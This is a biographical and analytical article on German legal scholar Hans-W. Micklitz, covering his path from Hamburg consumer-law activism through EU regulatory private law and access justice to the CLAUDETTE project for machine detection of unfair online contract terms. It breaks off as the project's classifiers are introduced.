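# Hans-W. Micklitz: career, main works and the path from consumer law to artificial intelligence

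## Education and career, from Hamburg and Bremen to Bamberg and Florence

Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz (born 1949) is a German legal scholar who works on consumer law, European private law and economic law. Consumer law protects people who buy goods or services from businesses for non-professional purposes. Private law governs relations between private parties and mainly covers contract, tort (liability for harm outside a contract) and property. Micklitz held a chair at the University of Bamberg from the mid-1990s and was professor of economic law at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence from 2007 to 2019.

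### Consumer law in 1970s Germany

When Micklitz began his career, German legal doctrine had no room for consumer law. The civil code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB), in force since 1900, treated buyer and seller as equals, and the rules of sale were much the same whether the seller was a neighbour or a department store. Udo Reifner, a lawyer and sociologist from the same Hamburg circle, set out the orthodox reasoning in a comment accompanying Micklitz's March 2018 tribute to him. On this view, preferring one group of people over another would endanger the rule of law, and the social purpose of a transaction should not affect the meaning of the law. Consumption was a matter for sociologists, since a market economy was supposed to be just in itself.

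Governments took up consumer protection faster than the professors did. President Kennedy had told the US Congress in 1962 that consumers have rights to safety, information, choice and a hearing, and the West German government adopted reports on consumer policy in 1971 and 1975. The Standard Terms Act (AGB-Gesetz) of 1976 gave courts a general test for unfair small print and gave consumer associations the right to sue over it. Trumbull (2000), in *Contested Ideas of the Consumer*, treats consumer protection in the 1970s as a new area of policy in both Germany and France, without deep national traditions. Many questions were therefore open, including how to divide the risk from a product between producer and buyer.

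The young lawyers who wanted a consumer law looked to labour law. Workers, like consumers, depended on a stronger party, and labour law had developed outside the concepts of the civil code. Reifner recalled that standard contract terms also resembled collective agreements, because both bound large numbers of people who had not negotiated them individually.

### Hamburg: Norbert Reich and the attack on the civil code

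Micklitz studied law and sociology in Mainz, Lausanne, Geneva, Giessen and Hamburg, according to *Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz*, his entry at Academia Europaea, a learned society that elected him in 2016. In 1976, while looking for a career, he met Norbert Reich (1937–2015), a young professor at Hamburg's Hochschule für Wirtschaft und Politik (HWP), a college of economics and politics. He joined Reich's group of assistants, and the two worked together for almost forty years.

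*Norbert Reich* (Falke and Plett, 2015) contains the eulogy Micklitz gave at Reich's funeral, which is the fullest account of what drew Micklitz to Reich. Many of the professors who taught Micklitz's generation had a Nazi past, and left-wing law students saw Reich, by contrast, as a hero. He had translated the Soviet jurist Pyotr Stučka's Marxist theory of law into German, and had studied Soviet law and American sociological jurisprudence, which looks at law through its effects in society. Drawing on this work, he demanded a new structure for civil law, with consumer law as an integral part, and supported the demand with a quotation from Marx. Micklitz said that the German private-law establishment never forgave Reich for that, and that it affected Reich's career.

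Eulogies tend to be generous, but Reifner's experience supports this part of it. Quoting Marx in his 1978 dissertation got Reifner labelled a Marxist and delayed his next post by a year. He then withdrew his application for the habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, after being advised that a political rejection would follow him across the country. The Bremen law faculty remembered a more moderate Reich in an obituary that Falke and Plett also reprinted. His colleagues praised his case for judging the substance of standard terms and his interest in undistorted competition, and wrote that he had no one-sided faith in either market or state. The two portraits are compatible. Reich wanted the law to correct markets, and he was a radical among civil lawyers because he insisted that this correction belonged inside private law.

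The HWP was a left-wing institution, and Micklitz remembered many of its debates between 1976 and 1981 as quarrels among strands of the Left. He and Reich still did practical work, editing a series of books, published in 1980 and 1981, on the consumer law of the nine member states of the European Economic Community (EEC). The European Commission had ordered the series as groundwork for a European consumer law. At that point the EEC had a consumer programme, adopted in 1975, but had not yet adopted any of the consumer directives the programme announced.

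In a second project, Reifner and the Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, the regional consumer organisation, took cases to court. The Federal Ministry of Justice, in a government led by the Social Democrats, paid for the project. Micklitz compared it to American public interest litigation, in which lawyers use lawsuits to change the position of a whole group as well as to win for a client. The Hamburg team wanted to base such strategies on empirical research. The circle's members wanted a different theory of contract and organisations able to enforce it, as well as more rights for consumers.

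### Bremen: a research centre, a journal and a thesis on repairs

The Centre for European Legal Policy (Zentrum für Europäische Rechtspolitik, ZERP) was founded in 1982 at the University of Bremen, which the young left-wing lawyers admired. Reich was its founding director and led it until 1991, and Micklitz joined as a researcher. In a speech at the opening ceremony in April 1983, reprinted by Falke and Plett, Reich explained why the centre was needed when European integration seemed to be in retreat. He said that ZERP saw the common market as more than a decision in favour of a market economy, and that its researchers would study how integration affected citizens, workers and consumers. He admitted that his term for this, "social integration", was still vague. He also cited a dioxin scandal of the time to argue that Europe had too little common responsibility for social protection, rather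 than too much, as critics complained.

Micklitz described the early ZERP as a place of fierce argument, where junior researchers presented their work to the professors in almost endless Wednesday meetings and took hard criticism as colleagues. The task, he said, was to lay the theoretical and practical foundations for a social Europe. He also saw, at least in hindsight, a change since Hamburg. Consumer law did become the spearhead for renewing civil law, he said in the eulogy, but the force behind it had shifted from the ideology of the welfare state to the rebuilding of the legal order around Europe. Much of his later work deals with the consequences of that change.

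His doctoral thesis, *Der Reparaturvertrag* (Micklitz, 1984), still belongs to the Hamburg programme. It is about the repair contract, a subject so ordinary that legal scholars had hardly looked at it. He submitted the thesis in June 1983, and it won the University of Bremen's prize for the best doctorate in 1984.

The BGB contains no repair contract. It distinguishes a service contract (*Dienstvertrag*), under which a person owes labour for a time, from a contract for work (*Werkvertrag*), under which a person owes a result. Courts treat repairs as contracts for work, which suits the customer, who wants a working car back and does not want to pay for a failed attempt. But the code was written for a craftsman and a client who settle the job between them, and this left gaps. Its rules on cost estimates applied only if the parties had discussed the price, which they often had not. If the bill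 ran far over the estimate, the customer could terminate the contract, but that was little help to someone left with a half-finished job. The code also had no rule on who pays for the estimate.

In practice the small print filled these gaps. Individual workshops seldom wrote it themselves; trade associations drew up terms for their whole branch, which is why Micklitz wrote of "collectivised" standard terms. He studied car repair, electrical repair and dry cleaning, and found an organised market in which associations, manufacturers and increasingly the state were closely linked. Consumers rarely took repair disputes to court, so he could not learn from case law what went wrong. He used the statistics of the arbitration boards instead, and identified three areas of conflict: the price, the definition and ordering of the work, and liability for bad repairs.

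He then treated each area in two steps, starting with an economic, historical and sociological analysis. High labour costs, for instance, led workshops to standardise their work, and customers who could not judge the technical side relied on trust in the mechanic. Contrary to what market models assumed, customers had little influence on prices. In the second step he turned to the existing legal solutions, criticised their unstated economic assumptions and proposed solutions of his own. He acknowledged that the Standard Terms Act had left consumer protection to the judges while giving them hardly any criteria, and that consumer-law theory had no worked-out basis for controlling repair prices. He ended by asking whether the cartel office, or collective disputes between trade associations and consumer organisations, could achieve what courts could not.

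In 1986 the group started a journal, *Verbraucher und Recht* (Consumer and Law), as an outlet for the network. Reich brought the editors together and divided the field among them: Reifner took consumer credit, Klaus Tonner travel law, Walter Stillner unfair commercial practices, and Fritz Bultmann and Micklitz unfair contract terms, a subject Micklitz kept for decades. Seed money came through the German trade union federation. Tonner, Micklitz and Reifner served in turn as managing editor. Micklitz recalled that the journal was constantly short of money for editorial work in its first two decades.

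### From dangerous products to a chair

At ZERP Micklitz also moved towards product safety, where European law was growing fastest. He and three Bremen colleagues wrote *Die Sicherheit von Konsumgütern und die Entwicklung der Europäischen Gemeinschaft* (Joerges, Falke and colleagues, 1988), a long study of consumer goods and the European Community. In 1990 he spent time at the EUI as a fellow, and from 1991 to 1994 he was a professor at the University of Applied Sciences in Berlin. There he wrote *Die Richtlinie über die allgemeine Produktsicherheit vom 29. 6. 1992* (Micklitz, 1992), on the general product safety directive that the member states' ministers had just adopted after years of negotiation. Among other questions, he considered whether the directive could stop what he called the import of unsafety, meaning hazardous goods arriving from countries with weaker controls.

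The same concern runs through his habilitation thesis, *Internationales Produktsicherheitsrecht* (Micklitz, 1995), which Bremen accepted in 1993, according to the book's record. Its subtitle refers to a "legal constitution" for trade in risky products. Micklitz began with the international trade in dangerous goods and then built a theory that joined a constitution of procedures to a human right to safety. He used this theory to examine three legal orders: the European Community, the world trade rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and United States export law. The part on Europe includes a chapter on whether individuals or groups hold the right to safety, and how they can take part in rule-making and enforce the right. He had asked a similar question about car repairs ten years earlier, but now it concerned the terms of world trade, which no national court could simply strike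 out.

After his habilitation, Micklitz took a chair of private law at Bamberg in 1995, in particular commercial, company and economic law. From 1997 it was also a Jean Monnet chair, a teaching post in European integration studies that the European Commission supports. Micklitz headed the Institute of European and Consumer Law (VIEW) in Bamberg and was a visiting professor at Somerville College, Oxford, in 1999. He published *European Economic Law* with the British lawyer Stephen Weatherill in 1997.

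During these years, Micklitz also worked on many projects that took European consumer law to new member states and neighbouring countries, and to India, China, Africa and South America. He described this work in a disclaimer at the start of a later essay, *Squaring the Circle* (Micklitz, 2019), where he also tied his career to the rise of consumer law in the heyday of the welfare state and to the transfer of law-making from the member states to the European Union. Legal scholars rarely declare such an interest, but Micklitz was letting readers know that he had helped to build what he went on to criticise in the essay.

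Writing from Bamberg, Micklitz opened his paper on EU consumer law, *The Necessity of a New Concept for the Further Development*, with a question that the Dutch scholar Ewoud Hondius used to ask in his lectures: is consumer law coming to an end? Micklitz saw no substantial change in the basic structure of the European programme since 1975 and 1981, even though the Commission kept giving its announcements new titles.

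### Florence and Helsinki

In 2007 Micklitz moved to the EUI, a university that European governments set up in the 1970s for doctoral and advanced research in law, history, economics and politics. He directed graduate studies there from 2009 to 2012 and headed the law department from 2012 to 2014. A grant from the European Research Council (ERC) funded his project on European regulatory private law from 2011 to 2016. He also advised public bodies in Germany on consumer policy. He was Finland Distinguished Professor at the University of Helsinki from 2015 to 2020, and Academia Europaea records a Finnish honorary doctorate in May 2017.

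He retired from the chair in the summer of 2019. European University Institute's *Hans W. Micklitz Retires* (2019) focuses on his doctoral students, one of whom, Barend van Leeuwen, credited him above all with building a community of researchers. The EUI now lists him as professor emeritus. After retiring, he became a part-time professor at the EUI's Robert Schuman Centre and, according to University of Rijeka's *Hans-W. Micklitz*, joined a research team under the legal philosopher Giovanni Sartor that studied the regulation of computation from 2019 to 2024.

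Two volumes of essays honour Micklitz. Kai Purnhagen and Peter Rott edited the first, *Varieties of European Economic Law and Regulation*. According to the publisher's summary, relayed by Ruehl (2014) in *Liber Amicorum for Hans Micklitz*, it includes critics as well as friends and covers private-law theory, competition, product safety, consumer contracts and enforcement. His former doctoral students wrote the second, *The Transformation of Economic Law* (2019), to mark his seventieth birthday and the end of his term in Florence. Rott had been his assistant in Bamberg, so both books come largely from people close to him. They are good evidence of how many scholars he trained, but weaker evidence of how the wider profession judges his ideas.

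In the 2018 tribute, Micklitz supposed that his old friend Reifner thought he had become "ever more conservative" since leaving the HWP. By then the two disagreed publicly about who the consumer is.

### The founders write their own history

Reich's sudden death in October 2015 led Micklitz to record the history of his own field. In June 2017, with ERC funding and at the urging of two Dutch colleagues, he brought the surviving pioneers to Florence and asked them four open questions about the early years. The transcripts became the e-book *The fathers and mothers of consumer law and policy in Europe* (Micklitz, Hondius and colleagues, 2019), with speakers from a dozen countries and the European Commission. In the book's abstract, Micklitz calls Reich his mentor and the father of consumer law in Germany.

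The editors wanted free speech and personal memories, and recorded the talks to keep their style. The book is therefore valuable on motives but less reliable on causes, since people who built a field have reasons to remember it as necessary. The sequel, *Making of consumer law and policy in Europe* (Micklitz, 2021), partly addresses this problem. The protagonists still write most of the chapters, but Niklas Olsen adds a historical analysis and Thomas Roethe a sociological critique. Reifner had described the first generation as academics close to the sociology of law. In the 2021 account, Commission officials are also important, because the Commission, cautious at first, came to promote European consumer law and helped to build BEUC, the umbrella organisation of the national consumer bodies.

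The Polish jurist Ewa Łętowska wrote the opening chapter of *The Making of Consumer Law and Policy in Europe*, in which she criticises the project the volume commemorates. She first met the idea of consumer protection in 1977, through German writing. In socialist Poland, where the law put state enterprises first, consumer protection served to strengthen the individual as a citizen. She argues that the early European programmes in the West were "productivist", because lawmakers protected buyers so that they would keep buying across borders, and that consumer law later came to support consumption as the driver of the economy. Reich and his assistants had hoped for a different outcome when they set out to rebuild the civil code.

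## European regulatory private law and access justice

When Micklitz moved to Florence in 2007, the big project in his field was a European civil code, or something close to one. The EU had legislated on contracts piece by piece, with separate directives on subjects such as doorstep selling and package holidays, and networks of academics wanted to replace these with general rules. In 2003 the European Commission backed them and announced that scholars would draft a "common frame of reference" for contract law. The Commission proposed a Common European Sales Law in 2011 but withdrew it in December 2014, ending the plan for a code.

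While lawyers argued over which general rules of private law Europe should have, the EU was opening up national markets for telephones, electricity and banking, and its market regulation already contained a good deal of private law. In a 2009 article, "The Visible Hand of European Regulatory Private Law", Micklitz proposed studying that law instead, and called this a "counter-project". Martijn Hesselink wrote in *Private Law, Regulation and Justice* (2016) that Micklitz saw this development coming well before most others. Hesselink, a private-law scholar then in Amsterdam, had sat on the Commission's expert group on contract law and was also a critic of Micklitz's proposal.

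An ERC Advanced Grant (agreement 269722) funded this work from September 2011 to August 2016. A copy of the EU's funding data, headed *European Regulatory Private Law*, lists the grant at €2,097,840. About a dozen researchers took part. One of them, Guido Comparato, explains in *Public Policy through Private Law* (2016) why the team studied energy, telecommunications, transport, finance, health and tourism. Traditional contract law takes the sale of goods as its model, but services now matter more to the European economy. Governments had liberalised or privatised many of these sectors, and lawmakers then used the contract between company and customer to pursue public goals.

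### Silos and self-sufficiency

The project's subtitle describes a transformation of private law "from autonomy to functionalism in competition and regulation". Autonomy is the classical idea that people make contracts for their own purposes, and the law enforces those contracts and interferes only for narrow reasons. Functionalism means that lawmakers use contract rules to achieve something beyond the contract, such as an open market or a stable banking system. The team called the result "regulated autonomy", because such rules both restrict and extend people's freedom. For example, a power grid owner that has to let rival suppliers use the grid loses some freedom of contract, but households gain a choice of supplier.

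The next step in the thesis is the idea that each of the main service markets forms a regulatory silo. Micklitz and his colleague Yane Svetiev observed that the making, content and enforcement of rules in each market follow a logic specific to that sector. Networks of agencies and companies, sometimes joined by public interest groups, do much of the rule-making and enforcement, and the distinctions between public and private law and between national and European law become less clear. Hesselink explains that this would look strange to a civil lawyer because such private law has no general rules, relies on standards and benchmarks more than on rights and obligations, and is not mainly meant for judges deciding individual disputes.

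Micklitz moved from the silos to a larger claim, that the EU was developing a "self-sufficient" private legal order. In the project's official objective on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, this order has three layers: the rules of each sector, general principles provisionally called "competitive contract law", and principles common to Europe's civil laws. The team qualified "self-sufficient" in the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, writing that full isolation would probably be impossible, and undesirable as well.

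Micklitz and Svetiev (2012), in *A Self-Sufficient European Private Law*, collected the papers of a workshop that examined four ways in which EU and national rules might meet:

- **Intrusion and substitution:** EU rules enter a field and take the place of national ones.
- **Conflict and resistance:** national law holds out against them. The best-known clashes are *Viking* and *Laval*, two 2007 judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice restricted industrial action by trade unions against companies doing business across borders.
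- **Hybridisation:** the two mix into something new to both.
- **Convergence:** the two grow alike.

The silos are hard to reconcile with the claim of self-sufficiency. If every sector follows its own logic, it is hard to see what makes them one legal order, a problem Comparato raises himself. The research weakened the case for competition, the obvious candidate for a common principle. In banking, financial stability came to outweigh competition after the crisis, and Micklitz described competition there as "suspended". For mobile roaming charges, EU lawmakers openly accepted that competition alone would not produce good results for customers. Comparato answers that the sectors still share regulated autonomy and an idea of justice, which Micklitz called access justice. The claim that this was a legal order at all therefore depended largely on access justice.

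Micklitz has since put the claim more cautiously. *European Transnational Private Law* (Beckers, Micklitz and colleagues, 2024) still refers to self-standing EU rules but adds that the field depends significantly on the private law of the member states. It describes the ERC project as inward-looking. The project's sequel, which Micklitz ran from Helsinki between 2015 and 2021, covered the reach of European private law outside Europe, including in Asia, Africa and South America.

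### What the project found in telecoms and energy

The findings on telecoms fit the thesis best. EU legislation on electronic communications regulates the substance of the service, but it also brought new procedures and institutions into national law. Customers and companies often take disputes they would once have brought to an ordinary court to a settlement body that deals only with this sector. In the four models, this looks like substitution, and it affects the courts as much as the contract rules.

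In energy, the team found fewer special contract rules and more direct intervention by authorities. An authority that suspects a company of harming competition can negotiate a "commitment remedy", in which the company promises to change its conduct and the authority makes the promise binding. Such promises can reshape the company's contracts with its customers and rivals without new legislation or a court ruling. The team reported on CORDIS that the courts have little control over this practice at EU level, while national practice varies.

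Elsewhere, national bodies and private groups used EU law to remove obstacles to collective lawsuits, which produced hybrid remedies foreign to the legal traditions of some member states. But in the service sectors the team examined, European standards bodies had adopted few standards, and those had seldom been applied. The team saw pressure towards convergence mainly where a service depends on a standardised product. So the silo is a good description of telecoms and energy, which EU legislation opened up sector by sector, but a poorer one of services in general.

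### From legitimate expectations to access justice

Micklitz began looking for a European idea of justice long before the grant. In the preface to *The Politics of Justice in European Private Law* (2018), his main book on the subject, he traces the search to 1993, when the Finnish scholar Thomas Wilhelmsson invited him to Helsinki to speak about social justice in European private law. His answer at that time was "legitimate expectations". In 2007 he gave a talk at the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, and had to ask how this European concept fitted with what nation states understood by social justice. He began to compare the history of the idea in France, Germany and England.

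Two years later he had changed the term to access justice. In *Judicial Activism of the European Court of Justice*, Micklitz (2009) argued that the Court based its social model on access justice rather than social justice, and had begun to replace national models with its own. Micklitz (2011) gave the fullest early account of the idea in *Social Justice and Access Justice in Private Law*. He had found the German word, *Zugangsgerechtigkeit*, in a paper that academics wrote for the German Catholic Church during the debate about reforming the welfare state. He cautioned that he meant justice through access to the market, not merely access to the courts.

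In the 2011 paper, Micklitz placed access justice between social justice and pure market justice, which he called libertarian. Social justice grew out of the labour movement. Under it, the state uses the law to protect weaker parties, such as workers, tenants and consumers, and to move wealth from richer to poorer people, and the law is judged by its results. Under pure market justice, the state may not redistribute by force, and everyone has the same formal freedom to make contracts. Access justice also requires the law to remove the barriers that keep people out of the market and to give them rights they can enforce once they are in, but it does not guarantee how well they do there.

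One of Micklitz's examples shows how little access justice can guarantee. In *Smith v Avdel Systems*, women had a lower retirement age than men, and the employer equalised the two by raising the women's. The Court held that EU law did not prevent this. Equal treatment entitled the women to the same conditions as the men, but it did not require the employer to choose the better ones.

Micklitz also acknowledged that the EU intended its labour and consumer law mainly for mobile, well-informed people looking for the best job or the best price, and only secondarily for the poor. Ewa Łętowska similarly complained that European lawmakers protected buyers so that they would keep buying, though Micklitz saw more promise in the result than she did.

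By 2018 Micklitz had broadened his definition of access justice. In the introduction to *The Politics of Justice in European Private Law*, he writes that it turns EU citizens' theoretical chance to take part in the market into a realistic opportunity. It also covers procedures for enforcing EU private law and institutions through which citizens can take part in civil society. It "distributes and redistributes opportunities", which makes it a thin version of social justice. In 2011 he had said that access justice did not aim at redistribution. The two statements are compatible, since opportunities are not wealth, but the later one brings the idea closer to the welfare-state tradition he came from. He also added a further stage, "societal justice", in which contract law would take account of third parties affected by a contract.

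Thomas Roethe, Micklitz's partner in many projects, told him that neither access justice nor the European experiment would ever work, and Micklitz reported this opinion in his preface.

### A household without an electricity contract

An invented case illustrates the differences. A low-income family has moved house and still owes money to its old electricity supplier. A new supplier turns the family down because of the debt.

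Under market justice, the supplier may refuse to contract with the family. The family is as free as any other to try elsewhere, and it formally keeps its freedom of contract even if every supplier refuses, but Micklitz would call this a theoretical chance.

Under access justice, the law has to make the chance real, for example by requiring a supplier to accept the family on fair and non-discriminatory terms and giving the family a cheap way to complain if the supplier does not. In 2011 Micklitz thought EU law already went some way towards this. Article 36 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises access to services of general economic interest, which include electricity. Most scholars held that the article alone gave individuals no rights, and the Court of Justice had not settled whether consumers have a right of access to the energy market. Micklitz argued that the article and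 the energy directives, read together, did support an enforceable right. But the family would hold this right against the member state, which has to put the directives into effect, and not against the supplier that refused to serve them. Norbert Reich called this problem "rights without duties".

Under social justice, one would look at whether the family can heat and light its home. The remedy might be a reduced tariff or a cancelled debt, paid for by other customers, taxpayers or the supplier.

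Micklitz's account is harder to apply when the supplier accepts the family at the normal rate but the family cannot afford it. On his account, fair conditions of access are in place and the rest is a matter of social justice. Yet an offer the family could never have afforded was hardly a realistic opportunity, and his definition leaves unclear how much affordability belongs to access. In 2018 he answered that member states remain free to add their own social justice on top, but they can do so only where EU law leaves them room. He had pointed out in 2011 that a member state may not go further than the EU in fields of private law that the EU has fully harmonised, and had asked who would protect the people who could not keep up with the efficient consumer of EU policy.

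### Hesselink's objections

Hesselink admired the project for its new perspective and for the courage to start it when everyone else was working on the code. But he found it one-sided as a complete theory of European private law.

Hesselink's first objection concerned the silos. Much of EU consumer law applies to all sectors, most clearly the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms. Hesselink listed judgments in which the Court of Justice applied it to encyclopaedias sold by instalments, mobile phone contracts, mortgages, parking spaces and lawyers' services. The directive is ordinary private law about what two parties owe each other, and the European Parliament adopts such directives in public. He proposed a different picture, a loose system with three pillars: the control of unfair terms, the right to withdraw from certain contracts, and remedies for goods that do not match the contract.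 Micklitz had compared the German civil code to a heavy tanker and consumer law to a sailing boat, quick to turn but exposed to political winds. Hesselink thought the real difference was style, because the European rules are simpler than the code and people can use them without lawyers.

This objection is right about the silos, but it applies less to Micklitz's work as a whole. The team deliberately left consumer law in the background because other scholars had made it so central. Its final report on CORDIS lists consumer law as one field alongside energy and transport, which misses Hesselink's point that consumer law cuts across them all. In the 2018 book, Micklitz largely fills this gap by making labour, non-discrimination and consumer law the core of his analysis and treating the regulated sectors as one part of a larger order. But this means that the silos can no longer represent European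 private law in general.

The other objections concern justice. Hesselink first had to decide whether access justice was a description of the values already present in EU law or a standard for judging that law. Micklitz later replied that it was both. That position is hard to defend, because a standard taken from existing law gives little basis for criticising that law.

Hesselink treated access justice as a standard and found two aims in it that can conflict. One is to increase access to markets overall, which utilitarians will like because more people can buy more things at lower prices. The other is to secure access for the people who are worst off, which will appeal to followers of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they also benefit the least advantaged. Up to a point, the aims are compatible. But if suppliers must accept customers with bad payment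 records, they may raise their prices, and some other households may then leave the market or use less. Access justice contains no rule for deciding whether helping the family in the example justifies these effects on others.

Neither the final report nor the definition in the 2018 book provides the general order of priority that Hesselink found missing. Micklitz does discuss balancing, and gives separate sections to universal services, to labour and consumer markets, and to relations beyond the state. This suggests that he preferred to weigh interests area by area. A judge or regulator may find that sensible, but Hesselink's objection stands, because this approach sets no general order and leaving social justice to the member states passes the decision to them.

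Hesselink also argued that access justice overlooks justice between the two parties to a contract. The main reason for striking out an unfair term is that the business would wrong this particular customer by enforcing it, though the term may also discourage people from shopping abroad. Similarly, a buyer's right to return goods bought online without giving a reason must be justified to the seller, who bears the cost, and the benefit to the internal market is not a sufficient reason. Hesselink thought such rights could be justified, for example because the buyer could not inspect the goods, but not on the basis of access justice.

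Hanoch Dagan, a legal theorist from Tel Aviv, reached a similar view starting from autonomy. As Comparato summarises him, he accepted regulated autonomy where it extends people's freedom and rejected it where lawmakers use contracts as a tool for other goals. Comparato replied that Dagan's ideal does not always match what the project found, and fits imperfectly where many of the parties are companies. That is fair as description, but a company can wrong a customer just as a neighbour can. The final report, if anything, confirms the gap, since the team assigned corrective justice to national private law and access justice to the EU's. Societal justice does not fill the gap either, because it concerns third parties. The simplest solution, which Hesselink himself offered, is to treat access justice as a partial theory and add an account of what the parties owe each other.

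His last objection was about democracy. In the silos, specialists set standards that bind people who had no part in making them, and Hesselink thought the project came close to endorsing this. He relied on the principle, associated with Jürgen Habermas, that people should be able to see themselves as authors of the laws they live under. His example of how things can go wrong was the sales law, which the European Parliament approved by a large majority in February 2014, after public hearings and open debate. The Commission dropped it later that year following an unpublished letter from five national justice ministers.

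The project's own findings support him. In the final report on CORDIS, the team described the agency and standards networks as "less scrutable" than the usual places where law is made, and its account of the energy commitments shows authorities changing contracts with little supervision by the courts. In 2018 Micklitz responded by including citizens' participation in the definition of access justice. He also explained complaints about the EU's democratic and social deficits as a clash between the national welfare state model and the limits a global economy sets on it. That explanation may be correct, but it does not make the experts accountable, and consulting consumer groups is not equivalent to holding a vote. Of the four objections, this is the most serious one still open, because it applies most strongly to the rules Micklitz brought to light.

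Hesselink recommended the 2018 book on its opening pages as a "must-read" but continued his criticism. He joined the EUI as a professor in September 2019, just after Micklitz retired. In *EU private law injustices*, Hesselink (2022) counted government by legal experts and the priority of the market among the injustices of EU private law. He rejected several blueprints for an ideal system and argued that democratic justice should come first. In *(In)justice in European Private Law*, Hesselink (2025) sorted such injustices into social, interpersonal and epistemic ones, where epistemic injustice concerns people's standing as knowers.

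## From unfair contract terms to machine-read contracts

Micklitz came to artificial intelligence through unfair contract terms, the subject he took on when Reich's group founded *Verbraucher und Recht*. In 2010 he wrote about reforming the European rules on these terms, Directive 93/13/EEC, and in 2014 he and Reich published "The Court and Sleeping Beauty", on how the Court of Justice had revived them. Online services then brought more new contracts under the directive than any consumer organisation could read.

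### The test and who applies it

Under Article 3, a term the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to the requirement of good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists examples, but a court may still find a listed term fair or an unlisted one unfair. The Court of Justice has added detail to this test in a few dozen judgments.

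There are two ways to apply the test. In individual control, a consumer is already in court, and the judge may raise the unfairness of a term even if the consumer does not. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. But few people go to court over an app, so the directive also provides for abstract control, in which a consumer organisation or public agency challenges the clause itself. Article 7 requires member states to have "adequate and effective means" of stopping businesses from using unfair terms. Countries differ in the role they give agencies and in whether they impose fines. They may also reach different decisions on the same clause. *Online Platform Service Providers on Platform 9¾* traces these different decisions to the directive, which sets only a minimum standard and leaves enforcement to national courts.

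Micklitz and six co-authors explained why the system fails online. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that reading privacy policies alone would take each internet user more than 200 hours a year. A consumer who did read the terms could only accept them or go without the service. Enforcement bodies have the authority to act but often lack the staff, and companies update their terms so frequently that a review soon goes out of date. Agencies rarely combine their efforts, though *The Force Awakens* (Lippi, Contissa and colleagues, 2020) mentions Airbnb as an exception.

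### The German advisory council's report

In December 2016, the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs, which advised Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, took up these problems in *Verbraucherrecht 2.0* (Reisch, Büchel and colleagues, 2016). The council concluded that consumer law urgently needed an update for the digital world. Micklitz was the only law professor among its nine members, and in the foreword the council thanked him for taking the lead on the report.

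The council described a system that relied almost entirely on consumer associations. Trade associations had been able to sue over standard terms for 40 years but had hardly ever done so. The usual remedy was an injunction, which banned future use of a term but left customers to claim back any money themselves. Suing across borders was so complicated that consumer associations were reluctant to spend their scarce funds on it.

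The English summary, *Consumer Rights 2.0*, sets out what the council wanted instead. A business would have to summarise its terms on one page of 500 words, and only the rights and duties on that page would bind the consumer. Any later change would let the consumer withdraw from the contract. Germany has a black list of clauses that are always invalid and a grey list of clauses that courts must weigh, and the council wanted to add to these lists clauses that let a provider alter or discontinue a digital service. It also called for a digital agency within the Federal Cartel Office that could monitor standard terms and might order businesses to pay back their gains from illegal ones. Micklitz had already considered the cartel office in his thesis on repairs.

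The council recommended regulating algorithms through a special act and spot checks by the agency's experts. It also considered "legality by design", the building of legal duties into software. Because code works with yes and no, the council could hardly imagine how anyone would translate a standard such as good faith into a programming language. Absolute prohibitions, like those on a black list, seemed easier to translate. A program might have to refer uncertain cases to a competent human. Article 3 depends on good faith, so by this reasoning a machine could not apply it alone.

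### "The Empire Strikes Back"

Six months later, *The Empire Strikes Back* (Micklitz, Palka and Panagis, 2017) proposed a more modest role for software, arguing that it could partly automate abstract control and make lawyers faster without replacing them. A research centre at Zeppelin University funded the work. Its director, Lucia Reisch, also chaired the advisory council.

The three authors divided preparing a case into four tasks: choosing the contracts, searching them for potentially unfair clauses, assessing those clauses legally, and drafting the case. The search was best suited to a machine because it takes a lot of time and a lawyer can check the results. They compared the terms of online platforms, found that unfair clauses were common despite the directive, and wrote a program that used a dictionary to look for them.

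The program found every clause that the human readers had marked. *The Empire Strikes Back* notes in an endnote that other readers might have marked different clauses, since the exercise involves judgement. The result also does not measure false alarms, because a program that flagged every sentence would also have found them all. Still, the program did not need to understand good faith to find the clauses.

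The authors urged policymakers to support such techniques and use them in enforcement. They rejected any "Orwellian future" in which the state controls individuals by computer. They also noticed that people who worried about mass surveillance had hardly objected to automated enforcement against companies, and admitted that this might be because nobody had tried it yet.

### CLAUDETTE: the contracts and the labels

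A dictionary can only detect the wordings its compilers thought of. With machine learning, lawyers label examples and the program learns which features go with each label. Micklitz, lawyers from Florence and Bologna, and computer scientists from Modena and Bologna used this method in CLAUDETTE. After a pilot with 20 contracts, they collected the terms of 50 online services, including Facebook, Spotify, Dropbox and Uber, which contained 12,011 sentences in total.

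The legal scholars Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak had identified five kinds of potentially unfair clause in online terms, and the team added arbitration, content removal and "contract by using", which binds people merely because they use the service. The lawyers marked each relevant clause 1 for clearly fair, 2 for potentially unfair or 3 for clearly unfair. They were cautious where the Court of Justice had not ruled. For example, they always gave a 2 to clauses that let a provider change the terms, although several examples in the annex support finding them unfair.

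| Type of clause | When the lawyers marked it clearly unfair | Clauses | Contracts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Limitation of liability | It covers physical injury, intentional damage or gross negligence | 296 | 49 |
| Unilateral termination | The provider may end the service at any time without a reason or without notice | 236 | 48 |
| Unilateral change | Never; always potentially unfair | 188 | 49 |
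| Content removal | The provider has full discretion or need not give notice | 118 | 45 |
| Contract by using | Never; always potentially unfair | 117 | 48 |
| Choice of law | Never; potentially unfair unless it is the law of the consumer's home country | 70 | 47 |
| Jurisdiction | Court cases take place away from the consumer's home | 68 | 40 |
| Arbitration | It takes place in another country or does not follow the law | 44 | 28 |

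In total, 1,032 sentences (8.6%) contained at least one potentially or clearly unfair clause. The share ranged from 3.3% in Microsoft's terms to 16.2% in those of TrueCaller, a caller identification app.

### The classifiers and their scores

The classifiers had a simpler task than the lawyers because they only had to decide whether a sentence was positive (potentially or clearly unfair) or negative. The team compared several classification methods.

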